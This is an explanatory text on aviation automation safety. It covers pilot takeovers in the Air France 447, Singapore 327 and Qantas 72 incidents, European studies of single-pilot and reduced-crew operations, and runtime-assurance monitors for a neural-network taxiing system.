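In the first minute, the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. At that altitude it can climb that fast only by losing speed, and it stalled near 38,000 feet. BEA simulated the same period, until just after the continuous stall warning began, without any pilot input. In the simulation, the aircraft rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

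The airline's emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed relies on this stability. The crew switches off the automatic systems and sets a nose angle of about 5 degrees and a known thrust, which keeps the aircraft at a safe speed even without a reliable airspeed reading. The co-pilots never called for the procedure.

The monitoring worked, since the autopilot disconnected within about a second of the first false reading. The flying pilot responded almost at once, well within the four seconds assumed for a sudden fault in cruise, but his first input began the climb that caused the stall.

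BEA attributes the first abrupt movements to surprise and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It finds it harder to explain why the pilot kept making nose-up inputs. He may have feared flying too fast. The warning display listed a maximum speed but no minimum, and it had no message that the airspeeds were unreliable. The flight director disappeared, then came back and at times indicated that he should raise the nose. An alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, competing with the stall warning.

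The other pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend. He could not easily see his colleague's inputs, because each pilot on an A330 has a separate sidestick, and he soon went back to looking for the fault. Later, the stall warning became misleading because the computers treated the extreme angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced it. When the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted.

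The crew could have lowered the nose in time at any point in the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, or for some seconds afterward. The BEA thinks that by about two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

### Other crews with the same fault

To help determine whether a different crew would have acted as Air France 447's did, BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them. The longest continuous loss of reliable readings was 3 minutes 20 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on Air France 447's left display.

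All 13 crews kept control and later got the autopilot back. Apart from five deliberate descents after a stall warning, they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, mostly because of turbulence and the change of control mode, and only once because of a distinct control input.

The crews did much less well at diagnosing the fault. Four did not recognise it as unreliable airspeed, and BEA found no sign that any of the 13 had applied the procedure. In two cases the crew switched an autopilot back on while two airspeed readings matched but were both wrong. Crews in a second, partly overlapping group of 17 events often said that the stall warning surprised them, and they tended to regard it as inconsistent with the situation.

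These crews therefore succeeded without the response assumed in the safety case. Most did so by keeping the aircraft roughly where it was until the probes cleared. The Air France pilots were also confused, but they made a large control input, as had the pilots of a TAM flight in 2003. Both TAM pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them pulling the stick fully back. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

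BEA's two groups and the TAM flight add up to 29 recoveries, against one crash. One failure in 30 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about one in 1,200 to one in six. The real rate may be even lower, because crews who dealt with the fault easily may never have reported it. But if only one takeover in 10,000 failed, the chance of a crash would be about 0.3% among 30 events and still only about 10% among 1,000.

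### An automatic landing at Munich

The automation on Air France 447 stopped and the pilots knew it, whereas on Singapore Airlines flight 327 it kept operating on a false signal.

On 3 November 2011, a Boeing 777 with 162 people on board was landing at Munich under a cloud base of 300 feet, with visibility of 2 kilometres. The captain chose an automatic landing, as the airline recommended in such weather. The *Investigation Report* from the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, explains that the antenna for the radio beam that guides aircraft left and right stands beyond the far end of the runway, and that an aircraft passing in front of it can bend the beam. Controllers keep other traffic clear of the beam in thick fog, but the weather that day was just good enough that they had stopped doing so, and the crew had not told them about the automatic landing.

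A small airliner took off ahead of the 777 and disturbed the beam as it climbed past the antenna. All three receivers on the 777 picked up the same bent beam, so comparing them revealed no fault. The monitors on the ground did not detect the disturbance because it was too short. The 777's autopilot has a function that can disregard a disturbed beam and hold the aircraft's attitude, but the aircraft followed the beam to the left.

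The left wheels touched the runway about six seconds after the deviation began to grow. At about 30 feet, the pilots realised something was wrong. The captain tried to start an automatic go-around, apparently just as the wheels touched. Touchdown disables that mode by design, so it did not engage.

The autopilot was still engaged and kept steering left. The captain began to apply right rudder about two seconds after touchdown, without effect. Seven seconds after touchdown, the aircraft left the runway at 123 knots. The force of both pilots' feet on the pedals then disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft swung back across the runway and stopped on the grass on the other side. Nobody was hurt.

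The captain could have disconnected the autopilot with a switch on the control column. BFU believes that the crew was prepared for a go-around, but one flown by the automation. That option became unavailable at the moment they chose it, and they judged it more dangerous to go around manually from the ground than to stay there.

The airline's manuals already warned that traffic could bend an unprotected beam and told pilots to guard the controls. No sensor on the aircraft can measure whether controllers are protecting the beam, but the crew could have asked by radio. The air traffic service told BFU that the controller, if asked, would have held the other aircraft back.

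Signal interference still disrupts automatic landings. ATSB's *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft* (2026) describes a practice automatic landing at Sydney in September 2025. Another aircraft interfered with the glideslope signal, which provides vertical guidance, and the autopilot lowered the nose and took the 767 below its intended path.

### Qantas 72

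The crew of Qantas flight 72 had even less warning than the crew at Munich, but much more height. On 7 October 2008, their A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending bursts of incorrect values. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received many warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers pushed the nose down, even though a pilot was flying manually.

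The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces this to how the computers handled a bad reading. They compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of two. If one of those two deviated sharply, the computers kept using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. When spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, this method let a false reading into the calculation, and the computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall.

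The command lasted less than two seconds. The nose dropped to about 8 degrees below the horizon, with enough force to throw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The captain recovered after the aircraft had lost less than 700 feet. A second, milder nose-down push followed less than three minutes later. The crew recovered again, diverted to Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first push. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, but nobody died. The ATSB calls the crew's responses timely and appropriate.

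The recovery is good evidence of skill under stress, though it was made easier because the wrong command ended by itself and the aircraft was far from the ground. The ATSB considers it very unlikely that this fault could have led to anything worse, so the flight does not show that the pilots prevented a crash. No pilot could have prevented the injuries, because the push was over before a pilot would normally have been able to react. Airbus changed the algorithm so that the computers would reject such spikes.

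The three flights compare as follows under the five premises.

| Premise | Air France 447 | Singapore 327 | Qantas 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe conditions stated | Held: the autopilot needed consistent airspeeds | Held: manuals described the unprotected beam | Failed: designers had not foreseen this pattern of spikes |
| Exit detected in time | Held: within about a second | Failed: no monitor gave an alarm | Failed: false readings passed the check |
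| Pilot told, aircraft controllable | Partly: clear disconnection alarm, no named cause | Failed: no alert, and the autopilot kept steering | Partly: confusing warnings, but controllable after the push |
| Enough time | Held: at least 46 seconds | Failed: about 6 seconds to touchdown | Held for recovery, but not for preventing injuries |
| Attentive and skilled pilot | Failed | Partly: alert, but relying on a mode that was about to switch off | Held |

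A safety case has to cover every flight, but a single flight can survive even if several of the case's premises don't hold. The Qantas flight survived because of its height, and the Singapore flight because of dry grass beside the runway. The 737 MAX crashes differed from both because a single false sensor reading could keep triggering the nose-down command.

### How often pilots deal with malfunctions

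Accident reports cannot say how often pilots succeed, and NASA researchers have tried to supply the missing number. Holbrook and Stewart (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, estimate that pilots manage about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident attributed to human error. In a set of slides, Holbrook presents the calculation as a thought experiment. It combines three published figures:

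- Human error plays a part in 70 to 80% of accidents, according to a 2001 review of civil and military aviation.
- Pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. This comes from audits in which trained observers sit in the cockpit and record what happens.
- Airliners worldwide made about 629,000 flights for every accident between 2007 and 2016, a figure that the pilots' union repeats in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024).

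If there is one accident per 629,000 flights and a fifth of flights have a malfunction, there are 125,800 flights with a malfunction for each accident. If human error contributed to 80% of accidents, there are 157,250 flights with a malfunction for each accident involving human error (125,800 / 0.8). At the lower figure of 70%, there would be about 180,000. The published ratio is therefore calculated correctly, and it uses the 80% figure, which is less favorable to pilots.

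The ratio of one accident to 157,000 malfunctions does not give the share of pilot takeovers that fail. ALPA describes the 157,000 cases as interventions that kept flights safe, but a malfunction can be a failed display or a faulty air-conditioning pack, and most would not destroy an aircraft if the crew did nothing for a while. Many of the accidents involve no malfunction and begin instead with bad weather or a misjudged landing.

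The estimate still gives good support to the narrower argument in Holbrook's *A Data-Driven Approach to Recognizing and Understanding Human Contributions to Aviation Safety* that designers who study only failures are working from a small and unrepresentative sample. The people whose errors contribute to accidents also handle problems that never become accidents, and a replacement would have to handle those too. Counting only their errors makes removing them look like an obvious improvement. To help measure how people handle such problems, Fettrow, Stephens and colleagues (2025) published data from airline pilots in a simulator in *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study*.

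### The working group on flight-path automation

The 20% figure comes from a 2013 report by a joint working group of PARC, a committee that advises the FAA on rules, and CAST, a partnership between the US government and industry. The group spent several years studying how crews use automation to control the flight path. It drew on accident and incident reports, cockpit observations, and interviews with airlines, manufacturers and training organisations.

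The group's findings give some support to both sides of the argument about backup pilots. The group concluded that pilots regularly reduce risks left by the rest of the aviation system, and that the system relies on them to do so. It also concluded that automation has contributed greatly to safety and precision. But it found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. It also found that pilots were still getting confused about autopilot modes and making mistakes when programming the flight management computer.

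The group also found weaknesses in manual flying, including handling the aircraft just after automation hands it over, and recognizing and recovering from stalls. It said that pilots generally manage malfunctions successfully, but was concerned about failures that have no checklist or only a partly applicable one. Both A330 crews received confusing messages that did not lead directly to the right action. A crew is likely to face the same problem when a learned function fails because of a condition nobody listed.

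### Why routine successes say little about sudden exits

Accident records alone make pilots look less reliable than they are, because they include only the takeovers that failed. If 10,000 crews handle a failure and one does not, the only record may be a very detailed account of the crew that got it wrong. Even BEA's 29 recoveries became known mainly because investigators looked for them after a crash.

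Successful takeovers on routine flights have the opposite bias. If malfunctions occur on 20% of flights, a pilot who flies 300 times a year would meet about 60 of them a year. Most come with a message and a checklist, and the crew has minutes to deal with them. A sudden exit from an operational design domain may happen once in a career, with no checklist and only a few seconds to respond. Handling common malfunctions well is therefore weak evidence that a pilot would handle such an exit well.

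An overall success rate can hide the difference between routine problems and sudden exits, as an invented example shows. Suppose pilots face 100,000 problems, of which 99,990 are routine and 10 are sudden exits, and they fail on one routine problem in a million and one sudden exit in five. On average they will fail about 2.1 times, so their overall success rate is about 99.998%. Almost all of the failures come from the sudden exits, on which the success rate is only 80%.

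Researchers would need to count sudden exits from the ODD separately, including those that ended well, to estimate how reliably pilots handle them. Airlines already record data on most flights, and a function with an ODD monitor could log every exit it detects, which would provide the denominator for a success rate. The count would still miss undetected exits, like the one caused by the bent beam at Munich, unless analysts compared the aircraft's path with an independent source.

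### From exit rate to accident rate

A designer can apply the earlier formula for the accident rate, λ × p, to exits from a domain by splitting λ into two factors. Let e be the number of exits per flight hour and d the share of exits that would destroy the aircraft unless a pilot took over. If a monitor detects every exit, so that p is the probability that a takeover fails after an alarm, the accident rate is

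e × d × p.

All the inputs in this example are assumed. The function leaves its domain once in 1,000 flight hours, and one exit in ten is dangerous, so a pilot has to save the aircraft once in 10,000 hours. The last column shows the result for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Takeovers that succeed | Accidents per flight hour | Average time between accidents in the fleet |
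|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 1 million | 4 months |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 million | 3 years |
| 99.99% | 1 in 100 million | 33 years |
| 99.999% | 1 in 1 billion | 333 years |

Only the last row meets the limit for a catastrophic failure. A success rate of 99.9% would be outstanding in any of the simulator studies, but the rate of catastrophic failures would still be 100 times the limit.

Missed exits make the result much worse. Let m be the share of dangerous exits that the monitor misses, and q the probability that the pilot fails to save the aircraft without an alarm. The accident rate becomes

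e × d × [(1 − m) × p + m × q].

A monitor that missed only 1% of dangerous exits would do far better than the runway monitors did with wrong answers. With such a monitor, if pilots noticed half of the missed exits in time and 99.99% of takeovers after an alarm succeeded, the accident rate would rise from one in 100 million flight hours to about one in 2 million. Perfect takeovers after every alarm would then reduce that rate by only 2%, because nearly all the remaining accidents would come from exits that triggered no alarm.

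Making exits rarer also gives pilots less practice at taking over, which can offset part of the safety gain. A tenfold reduction in e cuts the accident rate tenfold if nothing else changes, but by a factor of only about 3.3 if the loss of practice makes a failed takeover three times as likely.

The iced probes allow a rough check against real flights. According to the ATSB, the A330 and A340 flew over 28 million hours in total. If that is also roughly the exposure to iced probes, one crash gives a rate about 36 times the limit of one per billion hours, even though recorded exits happened only about once in a million hours. Unreported recoveries would not change this estimate, because they would raise the exit rate and lower the failure rate by the same factor. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single accident, which is compatible with anything from about one in a billion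 hours to one in 5 million.

After the Air France 447 accident, EASA required airlines to replace the type of probe the aircraft had carried, which should make exits from the operational design domain rarer. BEA recommended regular training in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude, so that fewer takeovers would fail.

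## Cockpits with one pilot on duty

The airline crews described so far had at least two pilots awake in the cockpit, and some of their takeovers still failed. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed flying large airliners with only one pilot on duty for part or all of the flight. If that pilot had to take over from the automation, nobody else would be ready to catch a mistake or share the work.

### Two ways to reduce the crew

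In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots take off and land the aircraft, but for part of the cruise one flies alone while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), only one pilot is aboard. EASA says either would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

eMCO is meant for long routes. Airlines now add a third or fourth pilot to the longest flights so that two can stay on duty while the others rest. With eMCO, two pilots would take turns, each flying alone for two to two and a half hours at a time.

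Pilots already do this for shorter periods. European guidance allows "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Hilditch et al. (2020) found that pilots at one long-haul airline took controlled rest on 46% of 239 flights. Supporters of eMCO can therefore argue that it extends an established practice, although controlled rest is meant for unexpected fatigue, on flights planned so that pilots would not need it. An eMCO flight would depend on the rest, so the crew would have more to lose by interrupting it.

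Flying alone is also routine in small aircraft. EASA has certified several light jets for one pilot, including the HondaJet, which must have a working autopilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck explain in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (2025) that regulators accept this partly because fewer people would die in a crash. A large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers.

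### What the second pilot contributes

In a two-pilot cockpit, one pilot flies while the other monitors, talks to air traffic control and runs the checklists. A pilot alone can repeat a check but may miss an error because of the same misunderstanding that caused it. A second pilot is an imperfect safeguard, too. On Air France 447, the pilot who was not flying noticed the climb but did not stop it.

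The second pilot also takes over if the flying pilot collapses. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US records from 1980 to 1989. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 cases. These figures probably overstate the difference, because a lone pilot who faints briefly and recovers may never appear in accident records. The true failure rate with two pilots could also be about 6%, even with 51 recoveries in 51 cases.

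Aviation medicine is unusual in giving the second pilot's takeover a failure rate. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may fly in a two-pilot crew if their risk of incapacitation is at most 1% a year, which is about one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that a tenth of the flight is close enough to the ground for a sudden collapse to be dangerous, and that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one such case out of 100. The accident rate per flight hour is then

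10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹.

Without another pilot or an automatic system to take over, the last factor becomes 1 and the rate rises a hundredfold. If the aircraft also cannot land itself after a collapse in cruise, the middle factor becomes 1 and the rate rises a thousandfold in total.

### The European risk assessment

EASA commissioned a study of both concepts. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre led it and published the final reports in June 2025. On eMCO, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how two pilots handle about 25 situations, such as an engine failure or bad weather ahead, and what would change in each if one pilot were resting. It draws on previous research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. It lists hazards and missing safeguards but does not estimate an accident rate.

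| Situation | With two pilots on duty | With one pilot on duty |
|---|---|---|
| The flying pilot makes a wrong decision | The other pilot may object | The pilot has to find the error alone |
| The flying pilot becomes incapacitated | The other pilot can notice and take over | Something has to detect it and wake the resting pilot |
| A complex system fails | The pilots share the work | The flying pilot works alone until the other has woken up and heard a briefing |
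| The cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet | Both pilots put on oxygen masks | The resting pilot may have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand and put on a mask |
| The flying pilot needs the toilet | The other pilot flies | The flying pilot has to wait or wake the resting pilot |

The last problem is toilet breaks. Zon and Roelen put the average time between them at little more than two hours for healthy pilots, while a rest period may last two and a half. If the flying pilot cannot wait until the resting pilot has fully woken up, Zon and Roelen count the flying pilot as incapacitated. A lavatory beside the cockpit would not solve this by itself, because somebody still has to be at the controls.

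### Waking up to an engine fire

People are often groggy and slow to think just after waking, a state called sleep inertia. Zon and Roelen found evidence in previous research that it can last up to 35 minutes. In eMCO, a pilot in this state might have to deal with an emergency.

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested this in DLR's moving A320 simulator. They planned to have ten crews fly twice each, but recruited only five, who each flew once. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. From 6:30 a.m., the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit, wearing an electrode patch that recorded brain activity.

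For three crews, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full 150 minutes and had the same emergency 40 minutes later, when the first officer had been awake for about an hour.

| Average time from the fire warning | First officer awake for an hour (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
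|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

The groups differed little in the urgent steps. They differed more in how long they took to clear the warning, mostly because one crew took 11 minutes, but Fischer and colleagues do not consider that step time-critical. Five crews are too few for a statistical test.

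The times are also weak evidence about the woken pilots, because they measure the whole crew and each crew had a captain who had been awake throughout. One of the three woken first officers did not think he was fit to act, so his captain did both jobs and checked his own work. The crew dealt with the fire, but if the captain had been in trouble, the only other pilot would have been one who considered himself unfit. The test may also have been mild. The two woken first officers whose sleep the researchers could record both woke from the lightest stage of sleep, and people usually feel groggier after deep sleep.

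The captains' tiredness is at least as worrying. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone. The two who completed the full period averaged 8.5 on a nine-point sleepiness scale after 90 minutes alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start and a ban on coffee made the captains more tired than they might be on an ordinary flight. But they also had to fill in a questionnaire every half hour, and some counted down to the next one to stay alert.

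### When the lone pilot asks for help

A resting colleague can help only if the flying pilot decides to wake them. In September 2024, Niedermeier and Buch studied this decision with nine crews in an A350 simulator in Munich (*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, 2025). The first officer usually flew while the captain waited, awake, outside the simulator. Cabin crew called four times about a sick passenger, who lost consciousness, recovered and finally had a heart attack.

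Four of the flying pilots recalled the captain after the first or second call because they expected the work to increase. The other five waited until the heart attack, when they had to divert. The pilots who recalled the captain early tended to have less work, since they could share the decision. In the debriefing, those who waited linked recalling the captain late to experience, and the more experienced pilots often said their main priority was reaching the destination.

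Pilots may wait even longer to wake a resting colleague on a real flight, because ending a rest period early would disrupt later ones and could itself force a diversion if the flight depended on them. An eMCO crew therefore needs a clear rule for when to wake the resting pilot, but the sick passenger's condition changed too gradually for a simple rule to work.

Three of the late callers chose where to divert before the captain returned. One of them picked Lisbon, having missed that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The crew caught the mistake when they reviewed the decision together, and diverted to Faro. In another crew, the returning captain also chose Lisbon at first. Three choices are too few to establish an error rate, but both cases illustrate how easily a competent pilot can overlook a notice.

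Under the procedure, returning captains had to wait 15 minutes before acting or joining in decisions, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Five of the nine did not wait. They had little reason to, since they had not been asleep, but Zon and Roelen expect real crews to break such a rule in an emergency too. That would be risky because people are poor judges of their own grogginess.

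The workload was often manageable. The flying pilots' median rating for mental demand, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 3 while they were alone and 4 after the captain resumed his duties, though individual ratings for the time alone ranged from 1 to 8.5. In a second scenario, with two hydraulic failures, the workload became high for some pilots. They considered a working autopilot essential for completing the recovery alone, so the arrangement would be weakest when the autopilot had stopped.

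Earlier NASA research with the FAA found clearer disadvantages. *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) compared a normal two-pilot crew with a reduced crew and a single pilot in a moving simulator with current cockpit equipment. Single pilots had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews and rated safety and their own performance significantly lower. But pilots overcame the simulated failures in every arrangement. This shows that one pilot can fly an airliner through a failure, at least when alert and in a simulator, but the sample is far too small to estimate how often a single pilot would be unable to cope.

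### Checking the pilot's fitness in flight

With one pilot on duty, that pilot's fitness becomes another condition that an onboard system has to monitor. In cockpits with two pilots, this is mostly the other pilot's job. Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 study in which pilots imitated subtle incapacitation. Their colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen want any system that replaces the second pilot's monitoring to detect incapacitation about as quickly.

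No single instrument can yet detect every kind of incapacitation. Cameras can measure how often and how far a pilot's eyelids close, which indicates drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light may make their readings unreliable. Software could look for illogical control inputs, but a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for long stretches of cruise. Sensors on the body could measure heart rate or brain activity, though pilots are likely to resist wearing them. A simpler option is a button the pilot must press at intervals, like the vigilance devices on trains.

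Cabin crew could also check on the pilot, perhaps every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment between checks, the average delay before anyone noticed would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. Cabin crew might also miss subtle confusion, and most cargo flights have no cabin crew.

A missed detection would leave nobody in charge of the aircraft. The autopilot could keep it on course without incident until the next check or the end of the rest period. But if an automated function left its operational design domain in the meantime, it would hand over to a pilot who could not respond.

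False alarms would wake the resting pilot, and the crew might be more tired at landing. Suppose a monitor checks the pilot on duty once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in one check out of 1,000. False alarms would then interrupt about 14% of 150-minute rest periods. At the 1% rule's rate, a sudden collapse would occur in one rest period out of 400,000, so fewer than one alarm in 50,000 would be for a real collapse. The monitor could first prompt the pilot on duty to press a button, and wake the resting pilot only if there was no response. This would remove most false alarms, but a drowsy pilot could also press the button.

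Drowsiness is far more common than collapse. In the study's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or about once in every 200 rest periods. This figure probably includes severe fatigue. The rate may well be higher when the pilot is alone, as the sleepy captains in the A320 simulator suggest. If a monitor had ended each rest period when the flying pilot reached a sleepiness rating of 7, it would have cut rest short on four of the five flights. A higher threshold would keep eMCO available but would leave very sleepy pilots in charge.

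Even with perfect detection, a replacement would not be ready quickly. If the system took 90 seconds to detect a pilot's collapse, the resting pilot took two minutes to return, and sleep inertia took 35 minutes to pass, the aircraft would have no fully fit pilot for almost 39 minutes. At a typical cruising speed, it would fly about 300 nautical miles in that time. Air France 447 was already stalled and falling when its captain returned to the cockpit 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

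### What the study concluded

Zon and Roelen conclude that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA's summary restricts this conclusion to current cockpit designs and the limits of the research, and lists the main problems as fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, physiological needs and detecting incapacitation.

Zon and Roelen did not conclude that eMCO can never be as safe. They could not estimate how well the manufacturers' planned systems would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details. A new cockpit could solve some of the problems. Zon and Roelen assume, for example, that an eMCO aircraft would automatically descend after losing cabin pressure and avoid other aircraft. They found no solution for cross-checking, because software can check predictable tasks but not every decision a pilot may have to make.

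In the 2025 edition of the European Plan for Aviation Safety, EASA has therefore refocused its rulemaking on introducing new cockpit technology in aircraft that still have two pilots on duty. EASA says a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness might eventually make smaller crews possible, but its benefit would first have to be demonstrated in two-pilot operations.

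This order makes sense, because a second pilot would be there to notice what a monitor missed. Collecting enough evidence on sudden collapse would still take a long time. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year with two pilots, the rate in the 1% rule implies about six collapses a year. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than one in 100 would take about 300 cases without a miss, or about 50 years at that rate. Simulated collapses could provide more cases, but only if they produced the same monitor readings as real ones. Data on drowsiness would accumulate much faster.

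The financial case for eMCO is also unsettled. Zon and Roelen expect airlines to pay for new equipment, procedures and training, but to save little unless regulators also relax the limits on how long pilots may work. They found no sign that regulators plan to.

### Unions, Airbus and Merlin

Pilots' unions oppose both concepts. ALPA, which represents airline pilots in North America, argues that the risks of single-pilot operations far outweigh the benefits. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) campaigns under the slogan "One Means None", meaning that a cockpit with one pilot has none if that pilot is incapacitated. IFALPA, the international federation, says smaller crews would seriously reduce safety.

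Airbus treats the problem as one of design. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck summarise a 2022 presentation in which the company called eMCO "an ambition for long haul flights". Airbus said the aircraft should manage incapacitation and drowsiness, reduce the pilot's workload, help more with system failures, reduce the risk of errors and allow a safe lavatory break. It also wants to preserve the pilot's role and responsibilities. The European study consulted ECA, IFALPA and Airbus, among others, according to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025).

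Both sides have a financial interest, since the unions represent people whose jobs are at stake and Airbus sells aircraft. Their underlying disagreement is about whether engineers can list everything a second pilot does. If they can, equipment might take over those tasks one by one. For example, a database check could have warned the A350 pilots that Lisbon was closed. The unions' case is strongest for errors that nobody thought to write a check for. Developers have the same difficulty anticipating everything that matters when they define a domain for a learned function.

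Merlin, an American company, has a system that flies the aircraft while a pilot on board authorises its actions and remains the backup if it stops. Having to authorise actions may keep the pilot better informed than watching would, although approval can become a habit. By August 2026 the system had completed a software review in New Zealand. That review is evidence of how the developers built the system, but not of how well a pilot would take over from it.

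### Support from the ground

A pilot on the ground could provide some of the help a colleague in the cockpit gives. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck describe two versions. In one, each flight has its own ground pilot from take-off to landing. They consider this unrealistic because the airline would still need two pilots per flight, and the pilots would find it harder to communicate. In the other, an operator watches several flights and gives full attention to one when its pilot needs help.

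Sharing an operator works only if the flights rarely need help at the same time. Suppose an operator supervises ten flights, each needing half an hour of help once every 100 hours. When one pilot calls, there is about a 4% chance that another will call before the operator is free. That calculation assumes the problems are independent, but a storm or a closed airport can affect several flights at once. The operator would then have to choose between them, or hand some to colleagues who knew nothing about those flights.

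A ground operator who takes over also needs a secure and reliable data link. Interference with the link could remove the backup from many aircraft at once, whereas one pilot's illness affects only one flight. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck report no measured takeover times for ground operators supervising airliners. They conclude that researchers do not yet understand well enough how boredom and sudden increases in workload would affect these operators. The job would resemble that of a backup pilot with several aircraft to follow.

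Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that an aircraft used for single-pilot operations would in practice have to be able to fly without a pilot. If the only pilot collapsed just after take-off or shortly before landing, the aircraft would have to detect this almost instantly, stay under control, choose an airport and land there. The pilot would then contribute mainly by making decisions in situations the designers had not foreseen. Such situations would arise without warning, perhaps after hours in which the pilot had almost nothing to do.

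## Automated recovery in place of a pilot takeover

A single-pilot airliner designed to survive its pilot's incapacitation would need to be able to recover by itself. It could use the same ability whenever an automated function left its operational design domain, making pilot takeover optional. This design is a form of runtime assurance in which equipment always performs the recovery function.

### Three premises and the objections to them

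The argument for automated recovery has three premises:

1. The recovery function is simple enough to verify by conventional methods.
2. It works in the conditions where the complex function does not.
3. The switch happens while recovery is still possible.

If all three hold, nobody has to guess how quickly or how well a pilot will respond. Engineers can also test equipment far more often than they can test pilots. A simulated taxi run takes about three minutes, so in about two months one computer could finish the 30,000 trials needed to support a failure rate of one in 10,000. But designers still have to state the domain and detect exits from it, which are the hardest problems with camera-based functions.

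A recovery function can be simple only if there is a simple way to end the task safely. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a stop. An airliner at 300 feet can climb away, which conventional autopilots already do. But an airliner low on fuel, with fog at every airport within reach, has to land, and a backup that could land it without the camera would make the camera-based function largely unnecessary. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) presents a working design but still asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

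The second premise fails when one cause disables both functions, such as dirt on a camera they share. Let c be the share of exits with such a cause, and r the rate at which the recovery function fails otherwise. Recovery then fails at the rate

c + (1 − c) × r.

Suppose the recovery function has a one in 10,000 chance of failing independently (r), and 1% of exits from the operational design domain have a cause that also disables recovery (c). Recovery then fails on about one exit in 100, and nearly all of those failures come from shared causes. The recovery function also has its own operational design domain. An automatic climb, for example, needs enough thrust and a path clear of mountains.

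The third premise looks easier to meet, because an automated controller responds in a fraction of a second, so the monitor can switch later than it could with a pilot. But if the monitor misses an exit, no recovery starts, and a recovery that starts when nothing is wrong can be dangerous, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX and the stall protection on Qantas flight 72.

### A taxiing aircraft that can stop

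Much of the experimental work on learned functions with automated recovery concerns taxiing. Boeing built an experimental system, often called TaxiNet, in which a neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline. A conventional controller uses the estimate to steer.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used a flight simulator to search for conditions in which the system fails. In some of these conditions, the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. They then used what they had learned to retrain the network. Retraining can remove only the failures that someone has found, and runtime assurance is meant to handle the rest.

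Cofer's team at the avionics company Collins Aerospace put monitors around the Boeing network. Three of them estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements to track the aircraft's sideways movement. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and also corrects the GPS estimate.
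- The inertial monitor works from measured accelerations and is the last resort.

A selector picks the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence. The system predicts where the aircraft would come to rest and commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, and its result helps determine when the aircraft may resume after slowing or stopping.

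Slowing down is a useful step between continuing and stopping. If an aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second with its heading 10 degrees off and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it drifts another 2.2 metres sideways before it stops. At half the speed it drifts about half a metre, so the monitor can wait longer for the network's estimate to improve.

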